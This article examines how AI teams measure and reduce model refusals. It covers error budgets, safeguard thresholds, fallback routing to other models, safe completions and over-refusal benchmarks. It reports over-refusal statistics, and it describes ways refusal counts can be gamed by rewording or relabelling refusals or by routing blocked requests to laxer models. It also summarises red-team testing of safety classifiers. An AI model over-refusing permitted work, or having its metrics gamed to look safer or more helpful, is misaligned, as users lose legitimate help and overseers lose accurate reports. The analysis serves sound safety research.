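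A freeze could also delay the repair of an overly strict safeguard. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. So a large fall in refusals doesn't have to come from answering harmful requests. But a team that strictly followed Thurgood's policy could have released the new classifier during a freeze only if it classified the release as a P0 issue or a security fix.

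### When the pressure disappears

The conflict does not arise if few of a service's requests are harmful. With the example's technical failure and detection rates, the writing tool could meet a 99.9% objective and keep all its justified refusals if no more than about one request in 1,800 were harmful. It would still have to reduce its over-refusals, but users would welcome that. An internal tool for a company's accountants might well receive a smaller share of harmful requests than this.

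A narrow safeguard's refusals may fit within an error budget, even on a large public service. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Counting all of those refusals as errors would use half the budget of a 99.9% objective. The model itself and other safeguards would add their own refusals, so the total could be much higher.

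A looser objective also removes the pressure. At 99.5%, the writing tool's budget is 5,000 bad events, which it could just meet by eliminating every over-refusal. At 99%, it would meet the objective without any changes. Companies use both strict and loose targets. In Google's *SLO Engineering Case Studies*, the retailer Home Depot suggests 99.5% for the first version of a new service, 99.9% for most systems not involved in sales and 99.95% for systems that sell things. Metabase's guideline is an error rate well under 1%, which the writing tool's 0.60% may or may not meet.

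Loosening the objective to allow for justified refusals would also allow more crashes. With a 99% objective, the writing tool would have about 4,000 bad events to spare, so it could be completely down for more than two and a half hours without missing its target. Google notes that lowering an objective is a product decision, because it also changes what people expect of the service and when the error budget policy applies.

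Finally, missing some objectives has no consequences. Google calls such a target "an SLO without teeth". It also allows for aspirational objectives, which a team tracks but has explicitly agreed not to act on. When Home Depot described its system for Google, it had objectives for hundreds of services and had begun to consider their adoption in development managers' annual reviews, but it had not yet introduced a release freeze. It tracked errors with codes in both the 400s and the 500s but set objectives only for the 500s, so a block returned as a 400 would have been recorded without counting against a target.

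An objective can influence a team even without a freeze. Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, told Google that missing its objective for a month helped it decide which fixes to make first. The two companies met monthly to review the results and agree on improvements. If refusals had counted as errors, they would have been discussed at those meetings.

Only a minority of teams seem to use formal objectives. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 24% of respondents said that their team actively used service level objectives or error budgets to detect or reduce performance problems, while 67% used dashboards or alerts. The survey received 418 responses from reliability professionals in July and August 2025, according to LogicMonitor's *2026 SRE Report* (2026). The question covered only performance problems, so some of the other teams may use objectives for planning. But many teams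 that count refusals as errors probably have no error budget to exceed, and any pressure on them to reduce refusals would have to come from someone who sees the number on a chart and wants it lower.

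## What can a team change to bring the refusal count down?

A team can lower its refusal count by making the safeguard more accurate, making it more lenient, or changing what the telemetry records as a refusal. These changes have very different effects on safety. Suppose the team behind the writing tool in the earlier example has to cut about 500 of its 5,495 refusals. The table gives invented results for each change.

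| | Justified refusals | Over-refusals | Harmful requests answered | Refusals recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 4,500 | 995 | 500 | 5,495 |
| More accurate safeguard | 4,500 | 498 | 500 | 4,998 |
| More lenient safeguard | 4,200 | 798 | 800 | 4,998 |
| 497 refusals relabelled | 4,500 | 995 | 500 | 4,998 |

The dashboard shows 497 fewer refusals after each of the three changes. The more accurate safeguard lets through 497 more harmless requests and no more harmful ones. The more lenient safeguard lets through 197 more harmless requests and 300 more harmful ones. Relabelling refusals lowers the count but changes nothing for the people who use the tool.

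### Making the safeguard more accurate

Developers can make a classifier more accurate by giving it better rules and examples. For the August update that cut biology fallbacks on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. Over several weeks, the company consulted experts, made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Some of the drop in fallbacks may have come from leniency, because Anthropic also narrowed its safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. The announcement gives no detection rate for harmful requests, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

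More context also helps, because a question that looks suspicious alone may look ordinary in a long conversation, or the reverse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of the whole conversation after each response. At a 1% false-positive rate, this assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. It doesn't lower the refusal count directly, because it comes after the answer, but Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

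Verified access provides information about the user that a classifier often can't get from the prompt. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which approved defenders get fewer classifier refusals for work such as malware analysis, while safeguards still block activities such as stealing credentials.

By August 2026 the programme had two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber filters from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests on requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made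 little difference because the model itself still refused. A team that counted only filter blocks would have seen its refusal count fall to zero, although its users got hardly any more answers.

The test covered only advanced tasks, so removing the filters may help much more with everyday defensive work. There is demand for removing them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had run into high refusal rates across leading models.

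Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is a similar scheme with three tiers. Applicants describe their security work and confirm they have certain security controls. They must usually let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, and the company may later narrow or withdraw their access. The programme's rules list what anyone may do without applying, including patching known issues and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code. This is what the engineer in the techtipsy incident was doing, so the refusal was probably an over-refusal by Anthropic's own standard.

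Companies can't pass verified access on to their customers. Anthropic's ordinary grant covers an organisation's own code and systems, and as of October 2026 Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. A firm that sells a code scanner built on Claude therefore couldn't use the programme to reduce the refusals its customers see.

Both companies also offer verified access for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to explain their proposed use, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and life sciences that only vetted organisations can use. Safety then depends partly on vetting and account security, because a dishonest applicant who passes vetting, or someone who steals an approved account, gets the lighter restrictions. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to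 have hardware security keys.

### Changing the threshold or the policy

Raising a safety classifier's threshold lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones, because it doesn't make the classifier better at telling them apart. Anthropic made the opposite tradeoff when it redeployed Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked a known bypass but flagged routine coding more often.

Raising the threshold could be worth it if a classifier then frees thousands of harmless requests for every harmful one it lets through, and the possible harm is minor. In the invented example, it's a poor trade, because the team answers 197 more harmless requests and 300 more harmful ones. But the threshold is also the easiest thing to change, so a team that wants to end a release freeze would be tempted to try it first. An engineer can often adjust it in minutes, while Anthropic needed weeks to rewrite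 and retrain its biology classifier.

A company can also change its policy on which requests to decline. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards, partly because the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Refusing to look for a vulnerability may have been justified under the old policy but would be an over-refusal under the new one. The announcement also calls this change 60% fewer false positives, which seems too generous if some of the earlier refusals followed the old policy.

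### Changing only the record

Relabelling refusals so that they no longer count as server errors, as Anhaia recommends, makes the error rate more accurate. But it would be misleading to then report that the model refuses less.

A team can also lower the count by rewording refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusal phrases and counts a close match as a refusal, whatever follows. A model that dropped these phrases would have a lower count even if it was no more helpful, and a full answer that began with a stock apology would be counted as a refusal.

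The refusal count can fall by accident when a company changes models, even if the new model declines just as often. Li and colleagues found that 92% of GPT-4o's refusals and 77% of Llama-3.1-8B's gave no reason, and that older models like these often used a template. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. A phrase list that worked well on the older models could miss many of the newer one's refusals.

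Developers may also change the wording of refusals to change the model's behaviour. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training examples that contain a refusal statement, an explanation, or both, as ways to reduce over-refusal. If a model learned to give only the explanation, a monitor that searched for the statement would record fewer refusals. Someone would have to read the responses to find out whether the model was also answering more harmless questions.

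Partial refusals pose a similar problem. *UpSafe°C* (2025) tests a method for making models safer, and part of the test uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On one set of these, the model refused 39.9% outright after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.1% under the new method. Most of that drop was offset by partial refusals, which rose from 1.0% to 9.7%, while full answers rose only from 59.1% to 60.2%.

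These partial refusals had a median length of 2,227 characters, close to the 2,787 of a full answer and far above the 48 of a full refusal, so a monitor looking for short responses would miss them. Some may still have been useful, because they could address a harmless reading of the prompt. *UpSafe°C* recommends evaluating them separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also uses separate labels for refusal and harm, since a response that doesn't refuse "has not necessarily complied".

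The hidden safeguards Anthropic briefly applied to Fable 5 were an extreme case, because they weakened answers without recording a refusal. When the company agreed to make them visible, a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. A customer's refusal count could therefore have risen because Anthropic had become more open about its safeguards.

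### Sending the request to another model

The effect of fallback depends on which model gets the request next. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers who saw frequent refusals from certain models try an older one with "different usage restrictions". Anthropic now offers automatic fallback instead, with more detailed rules.

Only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback. If the first model is overloaded or the developer has sent too many requests, the developer receives the error. By default, Anthropic chooses the second model according to the policy area. In most of Anthropic's benchmark tests, when safeguards interrupted Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 the biology tasks. Some policy areas, such as requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands.

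Developers can instead name up to three fallback models, but only ones that Anthropic permits. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted choice for Fable 5.

Anthropic's design assumes that an answer's danger depends on the model that gives it. The company says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. The same request might therefore belong in the "should decline" row for Fable 5 and the "should answer" row for Opus 5. In that case, the fallback replaces a refusal with an appropriate answer rather than a harmful one. The second model may also decline, and if every model does, the developer receives the last refusal.

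There was a commercial reason too. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called a fallback response "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The safety argument still seems sound, but only as long as the weaker model can't provide much dangerous help, so Anthropic would need to check this for each policy area whenever it changes a fallback model.

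Later turns may go straight to the fallback model, so a harmless follow-up question could get a weaker answer. The response always includes the name of the model that answered, so a team can measure how often this happens. Anthropic advises developers to set an alert on the gap between the number of refusals and the number of fallback answers. A wide gap would mean that many users were getting no answer from any model.

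People who test models need this information too. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary response, which typically scores zero and is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". If the tester switches on fallback, the score reflects the work of two models. Inspect records which model wrote each response, and testers can set it to report an error when a model refuses. According to its manual, Anthropic doesn't report the policy area of a refusal when a fallback model answers. Anthropic's documentation shows the policy area in the marker at the handoff between models, so the manual may be out of date.

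LiteLLM, a general-purpose gateway that gives developers a single interface to many providers, has no comparable safety design. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, a page in its documentation, describes fallbacks as a way to move from a failing model or provider to "a healthy backup". Developers can choose separate backups for content-policy blocks, prompts that are too long, and all other errors, such as rate limits. The documentation describes no check on whether a backup for blocked requests is less capable or has suitable safeguards.

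LiteLLM's logs record how many fallbacks it attempted and which model the developer first requested. Those two fields don't show whether a policy block or a busy server caused the fallback. Blocked requests have their own fallback setting, so a careful team could still choose a weaker model for them. But a team that thinks of fallbacks only as protection against outages may choose whichever model is most likely to answer.

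Suppose the writing tool sends every refused request to a second provider whose safeguard is as accurate as the first, and the two safeguards make mistakes independently. The second provider would answer about 994 of the 995 over-refused requests. It would also answer 450 of the 4,500 refused harmful ones, so harmful compliance would rise from 500 to 950. In practice, the safeguards would probably agree more often than this, so both effects would be smaller. Adding the second provider is similar to setting a more lenient threshold, because a harmful request now gets an answer if either safeguard misses it.

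### Refusals that cost money

Some refusals also cost the customer money. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if it concerns biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in areas where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. Refusals about cybersecurity or general harms are free unless they arrive partway through an answer, in which case the customer pays for the prompt and the text already written.

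An occasional refusal costs very little. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), so a refused prompt of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents. Someone who tried 100,000 variations of that prompt to find a gap in the safeguards would pay $400. A customer with long documents might notice the charge sooner, because a refused prompt of 200,000 tokens costs $2 before any discount for text the model has already processed.

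Anthropic's rule refers to the volume of false positives, not their share of refusals in each area. People doing harmless work in a rarely used area could therefore still pay for a fair number of mistaken refusals. A drug developer might also pay for refusals that Anthropic considers correct, because the company deliberately blocks professional biology research on Fable 5. If a fallback model answers, the customer pays for both attempts, but Inspect's cost estimates omit the refused one, so they are too low.

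Paying for refused requests gives a team a reason to reduce refusals even if they don't count against its error budget. The team could block abusive users before their prompts reach Claude, which would reduce cost and harm. It could also move its traffic to a provider that refuses less often.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, tries to make refusals less of an all-or-nothing decision. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its responses, one grader rates each response's safety (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

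r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score s is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score h is low. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safe alternative, so a refusal that offers such help gets more reward than a bare one.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It failed slightly more often on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think these extra failures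 were probably less severe.

Human reviewers also compared the two versions on illicit topics, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's response more helpful in 30%.

The difference between released models was larger. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than the older o3 on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to a biology prompt, the potential harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differed in many other ways, including overall capability, so the training method may explain only part of the improvement.

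The helpfulness scale also favours the new method. A bare refusal scores 1, the lowest score, and a response with safety education or general advice scores 2. A model that replaced each bare refusal with a paragraph of advice would gain a point each time, whether or not the user wanted the advice. The human comparisons are more convincing evidence of helpfulness because the reviewers chose the response they found more helpful.

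Safe completions make a simple refusal count much harder to interpret. On the pyrotechnics prompt that o3 answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the technical details and suggested published standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist of questions for suppliers. Its response began with "Sorry", so a monitor that matches phrases would probably count it as a refusal and o3's riskier answer as a success. If GPT-5 had given the same advice without the apology, the monitor would have counted that as a success too.

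The same ambiguity appears in OpenAI's May 2026 example, where a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw. Either a filter flags the conversation, or GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers defensive tools instead. The user gets no exploit either way, but standard telemetry would probably show a block in the first case and a finished answer in the second.

Later research has also tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between refusing and answering but steers the model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives. A monitor could still count these refusals, but it would count a helpful explanation the same as a flat "no".

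## Does refusing less mean helping with more harmful requests?

Making a safeguard more lenient usually means answering more harmful requests, but making it more accurate can reduce both refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones. People often misunderstand each other when discussing over-refusal because some are thinking of leniency and others of accuracy.

### The threshold curve

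Suppose a safety classifier blocks requests with a risk score of t or higher, on a scale of, say, 0 to 100. The detection rate and false-positive rate from the error budget example both depend on t, so we can write them as d(t) and f(t).

If the team raises t, the classifier lets through some requests that it used to block and doesn't block any new ones. So neither d(t) nor f(t) can rise. This is true of every classifier, however good. More harmful requests will reach the model unless none score between the old and new thresholds. The model may still decline some of these, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when OpenAI removed its filters.

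Plotting d(t) against f(t) for every threshold gives the classifier's ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the team to another point on this curve, while a better classifier has a different curve. The table shows invented results for the writing tool, which receives 5,000 harmful and 995,000 harmless requests in four weeks. In this example, the model answers every request the classifier lets through.

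| Classifier | Threshold | Over-refusals | Harmful requests answered | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | 2,000 | 200 | 6,800 |
| Current | 70 | 995 | 500 | 5,495 |
| Current | 80 | 798 | 800 | 4,998 |
| Improved | 50 | 800 | 200 | 5,600 |
| Improved | 70 | 498 | 500 | 4,998 |
| Improved | 80 | 300 | 800 | 4,500 |

The price of leniency changes along the curve. Raising the current classifier's threshold from 50 to 70 frees 1,005 harmless requests and 300 harmful ones, or about 0.3 harmful requests for each harmless one. Raising it from 70 to 80 frees only 197 harmless requests and another 300 harmful ones, or about 1.5 for each. In general:

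harmful requests freed per harmless request freed = hΔd / ((1 − h)Δf)

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, and Δd and Δf are the drops in the two rates. A very strict classifier may therefore have many over-refusals that the team can remove without helping with many more harmful requests, while a lenient one may have few.

The improved classifier at a threshold of 50 makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the current one at 70. But it refuses 5,600 requests instead of 5,495, so a dashboard that counts every refusal as an error would show it as worse.

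A real update can combine the two changes, as Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier did.

### How researchers test for over-refusal

Most tests use prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts written by hand, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The researchers attributed over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models relied too much on words like "kill" and too little on the rest of the sentence.

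For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process because 250 prompts were too few and newer models could already answer nearly all of them. They asked Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, to write harmful prompts and then rewrite each as five harmless ones that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other models judged by vote whether each rewritten prompt was safe. When the judges rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the researchers kept the prompt if the judges found the answer safe.

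The result was 80,000 borderline prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and self-harm. The researchers also made a hard set of around 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts.

*OPIUM* (2026) used 318 of the 1,100 prompts in the test set of FalseReject (2025). It sorted the responses into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers, so it didn't count every cautious answer as a refusal.

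The rates from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%, but Anthropic has since replaced both models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between good models. The relationship between refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones may still hold, though, and researchers disagree about it.

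### Comparing different models

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that the models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. They concluded that, in most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to fit this pattern. Its refusal rate on the hard prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7% over three versions, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The researchers admit that the hard set exaggerates the differences between models, because they chose prompts that several of those models had refused.

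Al Hasan and Biswas reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026). They collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four benchmarks: OR-Bench, XSTest, a set of hate-speech prompts and a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. They report a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. A trade-off would make this number strongly negative, because models that refused more harmless prompts would answer fewer harmful ones. Four of the models show how widely results vary on OR-Bench.

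| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek seem to be at opposite ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

The correlation of −0.032 is fragile, however. The audit's appendix gives results for 22 models, and the OR-Bench columns alone reproduce the correlation if one leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which also served as a judge. The other three benchmarks therefore seem not to have been used in calculating it. Without Airavata, the correlation would be about −0.40. A rank correlation, which Cui and colleagues used, is less sensitive to one extreme model and would be about −0.31 for all 21 models. With so few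 models, either figure could be due to chance, but they suggest a weak trade-off rather than none. That also fits better with the audit's description of Llama models as safer but more prone to over-refusal.

The two teams also measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model refused harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted how often it gave an unsafe answer. A model that responds to a harmful prompt with safe general advice loses credit in the first study but not in the second. Models trained to give safe completions often respond this way, so the link between refusing and being safe may really have weakened since 2024.

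Neither correlation shows what happens when a team loosens its model. Expert typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes. Similarly, a company with better data and more skilled staff may build a model that makes fewer errors of both kinds, but that model would still answer more harmful requests if the company loosened it. In the invented table, the improved classifier with a threshold of 50 does better on both measures than the current one with a threshold of 70, but raising the threshold of either lets more harmful requests through.

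The strong correlation in OR-Bench has the same limitation. Companies that care a lot about safety may have trained their models in ways that raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, even if no single setting controls both rates.

Comparing successive versions of one model is a little more informative. On OR-Bench, Qwen-1.5-7B had an over-refusal rate of 0.85% and a harmful compliance rate of 4.30%. Qwen-2-7B refused more harmless prompts (2.91%) but complied with far fewer harmful ones (0.33%). With Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal fell to 0.80% while harmful compliance stayed low. The second version looks stricter than the first, and the third looks more accurate, but the developer will have changed many other things between versions.

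### Changing one model

Experiments that change only one thing give a clearer answer. Cui and colleagues used system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to tell four models to be safe as well as helpful. All four refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5-turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral-large had a better trade-off, refusing around 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones.

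Researchers can also "steer" a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of several patterns that make a model more likely to refuse. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. The gap between the two rates was widest at medium strength and closed at high strength, when the model refused nearly everything. Changing the strength is therefore much like moving a refusal threshold, even though the model has no explicit one.

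*Constitutional adapters* (2026) found the same trade-off in both directions. Interventions that made models safer also raised refusals on harmless test prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, while the control interventions sharply reduced refusals but made attacks succeed more often.

Training can do better than this, but ordinary safety training causes over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless ones that sounded similar. For a while, one model even assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing ordinary prompts.

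Their explanation is that training a model to give response y to prompt x also makes y more likely for other prompts x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the model finds them:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much a change to the model's answer for x also changes its answer for x′. K was high when x was a harmful prompt and x′ was a harmless one that resembled it, and ordinary training barely changed K. So training the model to refuse a harmful prompt also taught it to refuse similar harmless ones.

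Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt, then ran the same safety training as before. The refusals spread less, as they should if the explanation is right.

*Refuse without Refusal* changed the training examples instead. Models trained on explanations without a refusal statement answered many more harmless prompts. The researchers think stock refusal statements make a model more likely to link refusing to superficial features of the prompt.

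*OPIUM* compares ordinary steering with a new method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model answered 33% of harmful prompts and fully answered 56% of harmless ones. Ordinary steering lowered these figures to 14% and 38%. With the new method, they were 28% and 61%, both better than the original model's. Compared with ordinary steering, the new method led to many more full answers to harmless prompts but gave up most of the safety gain.

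| Study and model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 5% → 6% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 7% → 9% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 28% → 19% |
| *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% → 71% | 2% → 6% |
| *Refuse without Refusal*, Mistral-7B | 49% → 75% | 0% → 6% |
| *OPIUM*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56% → 61% | 33% → 28% |

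The "before" figure comes from ordinary safety training in the first five rows and from the original model in the last row. The rows for Lu and colleagues use OR-Bench for harmless prompts because their method uses XSTest for training and would have an unfair advantage on it.

In these results, reducing over-refusal didn't always reduce safety by a similar amount. Llama-3-8B answered 26 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only two points more of the harmful ones. Still, the starting rate was 7%, so two points is over a quarter more unsafe answers, which would matter for a service that receives many harmful requests. The smallest Qwen model answered more of the harmless prompts and gave fewer unsafe answers to the harmful ones.

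How much safety declines also depends on the test. The 6% figures for *Refuse without Refusal* come from a set of harmful prompts called MaliciousInstruct. On another set, AdvBench, Llama's rate stayed at 2%. Across four tests of jailbreak resistance, its average fell from 21% to 20%. Reducing refusals may also have other drawbacks. After the method used by Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

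Lu and colleagues may have somewhat overstated their helpfulness gains, because they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* used a judge model that also checked for partial and overly cautious answers, so its gains are probably more reliable.

 *Refuse without Refusal* used a judge model that also looked for partial and overly cautious answers, so its gains are probably more reliable.

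*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) shows that an improved method can still have a trade-off between resisting attacks and refusing less. The method trains models on harmless prompts containing cues they have learned to associate with refusal. When the researchers used harmless examples that matched those cues less closely, attacks succeeded less often but the refusal rate rose.

### Anthropic's classifiers

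All the models in that table are small, and none of the experiments ran on a live service. Anthropic's reports on its constitutional classifiers, which are meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, include refusal rates on real traffic.

Anthropic's prototype, designed to be as robust as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version refused 1.74% and let fewer attacks through in automated tests. For this version, the company described many more kinds of harmless content in the classifier's rules, varied its training data more and reset its thresholds. But the attacks came from people who had been trying to beat the prototype, so the new version may have looked safer than it was. The 0.38-point rise mentioned earlier came from a narrower version for chemical weapons and amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations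 sampled.

In 2026 Anthropic compared four later systems. Testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the answer alongside the question | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
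| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Between the first two systems, the refusal rate and the vulnerability rate both fell by about half, as they should with a better classifier. The final version refused more than the one before it and had a lower vulnerability rate, but testers found only one vulnerability, which is too few to show a trade-off. At the earlier system's rate, they would have expected to find only about two. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

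When Anthropic chose thresholds for its chemical weapons classifier, it first set limits on false positives. One was an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. So a company can set a target for refusals without ignoring safety, provided that it also measures detection. A stricter limit might still have lowered the detection rate, but Anthropic's engineers would have seen the drop.

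### How far to trust the benchmarks

Many of these findings depend on each prompt being labelled correctly. In a check against expert labels, the three models that voted on OR-Bench prompts passed 16% of the harmful ones as safe. Cui and colleagues therefore estimate that up to 1.8% of the final 80,000 prompts could be harmful. That is up to 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard set. Since the hard set contains prompts that several models refused, the mislabelled ones may well be concentrated there, and some of its "over-refusals" may be justified.

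Other prompts are debatable even when nobody has mislabelled them. One asks for safe and legal ways to bring prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration. OR-Bench treats this as harmless, but a company could reasonably want its model to ask more questions first. The researchers also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it as too conservative, and choosing other judges would have changed what counted as over-refusal.

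Measured harmful compliance also depends on which judge reads the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, and the over-refusal rates they measured were almost identical across models, with a correlation of 0.990. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. One judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe for 0.11% of hate-speech prompts, and the other for 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help. A team that makes its model refuse less can therefore measure the drop in over-refusal much more reliably than any rise in harmful compliance.

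One of the researchers checked 50 cases where the judges disagreed and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. If the judges gave different labels in every case, these counts can't both be right, because they could total at most 50. The audit's XSTest rates also look too low, because they all match whole numbers of prompts out of the full test's 450 rather than its 250 safe prompts. If the researchers divided by the wrong total, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not the reported 4.22%. Neither problem changes the OR-Bench figures above.

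A model may also refuse one wording of a request and answer another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts for *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* and kept the roughly 10,000 that passed automatic checks. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the model had answered, and scored how differently the model processed them. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini refused similar shares of the prompts, 4.7% and 3.8%. But 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the researchers' threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with 6% of GPT-4o mini's.

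Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. The checks kept only prompts with a medium risk score, which excluded the most clearly harmless ones, and allowed paraphrases that were only moderately similar in meaning. Anonto and colleagues also say, as background, that false refusals "push developers to loosen safety constraints", but they don't test this.

Framing can matter even more than wording. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four leading models to write fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims. A single model's refusal rate could change by nearly 100 percentage points depending on the framing and the fallacy requested. A benchmark that uses only one framing could therefore make the same model look very strict or very lenient.

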